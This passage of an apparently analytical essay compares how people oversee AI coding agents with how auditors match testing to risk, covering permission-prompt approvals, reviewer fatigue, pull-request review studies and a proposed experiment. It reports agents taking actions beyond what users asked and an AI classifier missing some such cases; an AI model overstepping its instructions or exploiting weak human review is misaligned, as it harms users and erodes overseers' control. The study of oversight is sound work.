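| Reads nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Reads everything | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |
| Reads only the 50 that look riskiest | 50 | 10 | 99% |

The first reviewer checks every request lightly, the second checks every request thoroughly, and only the third checks riskier requests more carefully. Yet their approval rates are within one percentage point of each other. To tell the reviewers apart, researchers need to know how long each one spent on each request and how many of the dangerous requests each one caught.

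Users rejected the plans Claude Code presented for approval 39% of the time, more often than they rejected its commands. This doesn't show that they considered plans riskier, because people can also reject a plan when they prefer another approach.

Anthropic also described an experiment that does vary the danger. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. If they refused ordinary commands about 3% of the time, as Claude Code users do, then they responded to the danger by refusing four to five times as often, though they still let most of the dangerous commands through.

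The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The later commands were no safer, so lower risk can't explain the drop. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although the testers who saw more than 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start.

These testers had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own code. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces manual approval with an automated check. The experiment recorded decisions rather than reading time, so it measured how well people caught danger but not how much effort they put in.

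People did better in a smaller experiment with plainer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant tried to take 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action separately allowed 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the unnecessary ones.

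These 34 participants also seemed to consider the consequences. Thirty let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but which could do little harm. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was traveling. The catch rate was higher than in Anthropic's experiment, possibly because unwanted actions made up more than a third of the total, whereas a reviewer of real commands may see dozens of safe ones before a dangerous one.

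### Experienced users and complex tasks

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new Claude Code users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. In an auditor's terms, they changed the timing of their checks from before each action to during the work. This may be sensible when the agent can undo its mistakes, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has already sent an email.

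On Anthropic's service for software developers, 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Under the audit risk model, work that is more likely to contain errors should get more checking, so this pattern is backwards if complex work contains more errors. But complexity is a poor measure of risk. Writing a compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run) is complex but mostly harmless, while a single line of code can delete a database. People also can't easily approve every step of a task with thousands of steps, so they may check the result instead.

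The same study used Claude to score the risk and autonomy of nearly a million actions from 1 to 10. After grouping similar actions, Anthropic found few groups that scored high on both. This isn't good evidence that people supervise risky work more closely, because the vast majority of actions were low-risk, so few groups would score high on both even if autonomy had nothing to do with risk. Also, the autonomy score reflects how independently the agent acted, and someone may still have checked its work afterwards.

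Wu and colleagues found that the autonomy developers gave their agents varied more between developers than between kinds of work. Similarly, Wright and Mock's 21 auditors divided the same 150 hours quite differently. Wu and colleagues' finding suggests that a reviewer's habits matter a lot, but each developer could still be checking riskier work more closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions without close review. Perhaps heavy users hear about more incidents and also tire of answering more prompts.

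### How many code changes a person reviews

Much of the evidence on code review comes from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents submitted on GitHub. Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 of them from popular projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and people visibly took part in the remaining 16%.

Duma and colleagues point out that someone can read a change and merge it without comment, so these figures don't necessarily show neglect. In projects that also had pull requests from human authors, people took part in 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the humans'. The study didn't measure risk, so it can't show whether people reviewed the changes that most needed it.

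The figures are also old, because AIDev's pull requests date mainly from mid-2025. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed projects for longer, using a different dataset. The share of merged agent pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for pull requests written by humans. Some of these reviews came from the developer who had given the agent the task. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than humans' code depends on whether those reviews count as independent.

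### Following the same reviewers over time

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in the AIDev dataset. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments per review fell by 22%, from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The size of the code changes stayed about the same, and approval of human authors' code did not rise over the period. Yu and colleagues thought habit was the most likely explanation.

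The researchers' main argument was that reviewers who had come to trust agents for good reasons would approve more often but comment just as much. This is doubtful, because people mostly comment on problems. If the code improved, a reviewer who read every line as carefully as before would have less to say. All of the main agents received updates in 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality.

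Reading less carefully could still be a reasonable response to a good record. Bedard's auditors often cited clean results in past audits as a reason for cutting tests, and the audit risk model allows for this. The pull request study follows the same people, as a change test does, but a change test also requires evidence of whether risk changed, which the size of a pull request doesn't provide.

Yu and colleagues' results are compatible with the rise in human review that Agarwal and colleagues found, because more pull requests may now get a review while each review becomes lighter.

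### Security changes compared with other changes

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a level test. It identified 1,293 agent pull requests in AIDev that concerned security, such as changes to how users log in. Mistakes in such code can do serious harm, so reviewers who match their checking to risk should check it more. The median security change stayed open for 3.92 hours, compared with 0.11 hours (about seven minutes) for other changes.

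Most of this enormous gap comes from differences between agents. OpenAI's Codex submitted about two thirds of the other pull requests but only about a fifth of the security ones, and at least half of its pull requests of each kind closed within five minutes. The comparison is more modest within each agent:

| Agent | Median hours open, security | Median hours open, other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
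| Devin | 23.76 | 7.68 | 3.1 |
| Copilot | 18.32 | 12.87 | 1.4 |
| Claude Code | 5.13 | 1.71 | 3.0 |
| Cursor | 1.08 | 0.89 | 1.2 |
| Codex | 0.07 | 0.02 | about 3.5 |
| All agents | 3.92 | 0.11 | 36 |

Security changes stayed open longer than other changes for all five agents, which is some evidence that reviewers respond to risk. Human authors' security changes also stayed open longer, with a median of 7.0 hours compared with 4.4 hours for their other changes.

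Size explains part of the remaining difference. Siddiq and colleagues split the pull requests into three groups by the length of their descriptions. In the group with the longest descriptions, security changes took a median of 16.5 hours to close, compared with 5.7 hours for other changes. In the other two groups, both kinds closed within minutes. The group with the longest descriptions has no upper limit on length, so its security changes could still be larger than its other changes.

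The time a pull request stays open is also a poor measure of reviewers' effort, since a request can wait all night for a two-minute review. Yu and colleagues found that the median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while the number of comments fell.

Security changes received an average of 2.5 review comments and other changes 1.0, which Siddiq and colleagues took as evidence that reviewers were doing more than waiting. But the security changes were more than three times as long, so the averages work out at about 0.5 comments per 1,000 changed lines for security and 0.6 for the rest. AI agents may also have written some of the comments, since Duma and colleagues found that agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' pull requests in AIDev.

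### Changes merged within a minute

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, found that 28.3% of agent pull requests in the AIDev dataset were merged in under a minute. Of these, 7.1% touched critical configuration files, where a small mistake can break a whole system, compared with 18.4% of the others. It follows that about 13% of the pull requests that touched critical configuration files were merged in under a minute, compared with about 31% of the rest.

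About 98% of the instant merges came from Codex, so this pattern could reflect either a sensible response to risk or Codex's users giving it fewer configuration tasks. An instant merge also doesn't prove that nobody read the code, because the developer may have checked it before opening the pull request.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users asked for corrections after about 46% of prompts, whether the agent wrote all the code or the user and the agent wrote it together. More corrections might have been useful when the agent wrote all the code, because it introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when they wrote it together. This comparison includes a kind of risk and a kind of effort, but only for whole groups of sessions. Users may not have known that the code was less secure, and many of their corrections probably had nothing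 to do with security.

Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, found that the information available when a pull request opened explained only a modest part of the variation in review effort, as measured by comments and merge times. They suggested that reviewers' availability and each team's practices matter a great deal. As with a low R² in an audit study, this doesn't mean reviewers ignore risk.

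### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers generally describe their checking as selective. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they adjusted how closely they oversaw agents according to risk, the importance of the task, trust and time pressure. The 239 practitioners in Rahman and colleagues' survey said their review effort depended on whether a pull request was limited in scope, came with evidence that it worked, and had someone who would take responsibility for it. These three features partly reflect risk and partly reflect how much work the review will take.

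*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 respondents to rank eight review activities by time spent, with 1 for the most. Running the code or trying it out had an average rank of 5.98 for changes written by humans and 4.91 for changes written by AI. Writing feedback ranked lower for AI's changes than for humans'. So reviewers say they do a different mix of checking when the author is an AI. Ranks can't show whether they also do more checking overall, because one activity can only move up if another moves down. Mock and Wright had a similar problem when they measured testing as a share of audit hours.

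These answers deserve some caution. Auditors would probably say that they follow risk too, and their files often show otherwise.

### What may carry over from auditing

Defaults seem likely to affect reviewers much as prefilled forms affected auditors. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Someone may set such a rule while working on a hobby project and forget about it when the agent later gets access to customers' data. The old rule then carries over as last year's audit program does, but without the user having to copy it.

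People can also fill in a form without distinguishing between risks. Yan asked 35 of the participants to set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 16 people chose it all four times, much like the auditors who labeled every risk "moderate". When the assistant then asked about an unnecessary action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% among people who had set no rules. Having a rule may have made them feel protected. But this comparison was exploratory, and Yan added some people to the rule-setting group without random assignment.

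Fear of blame could lead reviewers to match their checking to risk more closely or less closely. Wu and colleagues cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, who would give AI less autonomy in work where they were responsible for the outcome. Responsibility may therefore lead people to check more. It may also lead them to check whatever a manager is likely to ask about, as auditors did with accounts that inspectors were likely to examine. A standard checklist could protect a reviewer from blame, much as a standard audit program protects an auditor.

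### What may be different

An auditor may go years without seeing a material error, and so has little chance to learn whether the risk ratings were accurate. Someone who reviews hundreds of agent tasks can learn much faster. If one kind of task fails 20% of the time and another 2%, a reviewer who carefully checks 50 of each will find about ten errors in the first group and one in the second. Reviewers have to check some supposedly safe tasks to learn this, which is another reason for the unpredictable testing that audit standards require. Reviewing so many tasks is also tiring, so reviewers may learn more about the risks but do each review less well.

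Agents' work leaves fuller records than an audit does. Software can log every command, code change and approval, whereas researchers studying audits have often had to rely on questionnaires. But an ordinary log shows only that someone clicked "approve", not whether they read anything first.

Software can also sort work by risk before a person sees it, so the response to risk needn't depend on the reviewer's habits. In Claude Code's auto mode, reading files and editing them within the project go ahead without a check, while an AI classifier judges riskier actions such as shell commands. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the decisions go back to the user. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could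 be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to infrastructure themselves.

Sending risky work to a person doesn't guarantee that they will catch the problem. In another part of Yan's experiment, a model let eight of the 18 actions through and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven unnecessary ones. Users approved 46% of the unnecessary actions. People who decided on all 18 actions themselves approved slightly fewer, 40%, though the difference could be due to chance.

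The sorting did save time. These users averaged 120 seconds in total, or 12 seconds per decision, while people who decided on all 18 actions averaged 142 seconds, or about 8 per decision. If both groups spent the same time on the ten referred actions, the second group spent only about 3 seconds on each of the other eight, and so was already matching its effort to risk. Alternatively, it may have rushed through all 18 actions. Separate times for each action would show which explanation is right.

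The software may also rank changes by how much discussion they will need instead of how risky they are. Dao and colleagues built a model that predicts which pull requests will need the most discussion. A reviewer who looked at only the 20% it ranked highest would see 69% of those that need the most. This helps a busy team plan its time, but a one-line change to a login check may need no discussion and still do great damage.

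### How much risk ratings could help

Suppose agents complete 100 tasks and a reviewer has time to check 30. Ten of the tasks each have a 20% chance of containing an error, and the other 90 each have a 2% chance. That makes 3.8 expected errors, 2 in the risky tasks and 1.8 in the rest. Assume the reviewer catches every error in the tasks they check.

| How the reviewer chooses 30 tasks | Expected errors caught |
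|---|---|
| At random | 1.14 |
| Ten flagged tasks first, all of them truly risky | 2.4 |
| Ten flagged tasks first, five of them truly risky | 1.7 |
| Ten flagged tasks first, one of them truly risky | 1.14 |

With perfect flags, the reviewer catches both of the errors expected in the risky tasks, plus another 0.4 on average by checking 20 of the other 90 tasks at random. If only half of the flags are right, the reviewer catches an expected 1.1 errors in the flagged tasks and 0.6 in the 20 others. The flags in the last row are no better than choosing at random, because one task in ten is risky anyway.

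Flags can become half wrong because nobody updates them. Suppose they were all correct when the team made them, but five of the risky tasks have since become safe and five safe ones have become risky. A reviewer who follows the old flags catches 1.7 errors instead of 2.4.

Ratings matter most when time is short. With time for only ten tasks, perfect flags raise the expected number of errors caught from 0.38 to 2. With time for 80, they raise it only from 3.04 to 3.4. A team with time to check every task thoroughly doesn't need ratings, so uniform review is a good policy for it.

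Uniformly light review is harder to defend. A reviewer who spends the same total time skimming all 100 tasks has to notice 30% of the errors to do as well as carefully checking 30 random tasks, and 63% to match perfect flags. Anthropic's testers noticed 13.6% of the dangerous commands. At that rate, skimming all 100 tasks would catch about half an error on average, though the real figure could be quite different because reading code differs from approving commands.

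The example treats all errors as equally harmful. A team should also prioritize tasks where an error would do the most damage, even if errors there are rare.

### The missing study

A company that uses coding agents could use its own records to find out whether reviewers check riskier work more closely. For each task, someone who won't review it would rate the chance of a serious error and the harm it could cause. The reviewer would give a separate rating before starting. The independent rating matters because reviewers who are short of time might rate a task as safe to justify a quick look, just as auditors may rate risk as low to justify a small sample.

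The company's software would then record how many minutes the reviewer spent on the task, excluding the time the task waited in a queue. It would also record whether the reviewer ran the code, whether they checked actions before or after the agent took them, and whether a more senior colleague took part. These measures cover the extent, nature, timing and staffing of the review.

For the level test, researchers would measure how much more time reviewers spent on riskier tasks, comparing tasks of similar size from the same agent and the same reviewer. For the change test, they would track parts of the product whose risk had changed, such as a page that once only displayed prices but now takes payments. If reviewers respond to risk, they should spend more time on that page after the change, while their time on unchanged pages stays about the same. Risk probably changes more often in software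 than in the audit files, where risk ratings hardly changed from one year to the next.

Neither test could prove that the rating itself caused the extra checking, because risky tasks may also be more interesting or harder to read. To test this, the software could randomly label tasks of middling risk "higher" or "lower". Any consistent difference in checking time would then come from the label. A second person would have to check every task labeled "lower" before release, so that the experiment didn't let errors through.

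If reviews take 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the researchers would need about 400 tasks with each label to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-minute difference in average review time. A large team could review that many tasks in a few weeks, while an audit firm, which audits each client once a year, might need several years to do a comparable number of audits.

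Minutes alone can't separate light review from thorough review, so the researchers would also plant known errors in some tasks and remove them before release. About 390 planted errors under each label would be enough to detect a rise in the share that reviewers find from 50% to 60%. The two measures together would allow these interpretations:

| Time on tasks labeled "higher" | Planted errors found | Likely interpretation |
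|---|---|---|
| Same as "lower" | Few under either label | Uniformly light review |
| Same as "lower" | Most under either label | Uniformly thorough review |
| More than "lower" | More under "higher" | Checking follows risk and helps |
| More than "lower" | No more under "higher" | Extra time on unsuitable checks |

The last row would be the reviewers' version of the audit seniors who responded to a warning by enlarging their samples.

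Reviewers who know they are being timed may check everything more carefully than usual. The company could estimate this effect by comparing how many planted errors reviewers find in the first week with how many they find two months later, when they are used to being timed.
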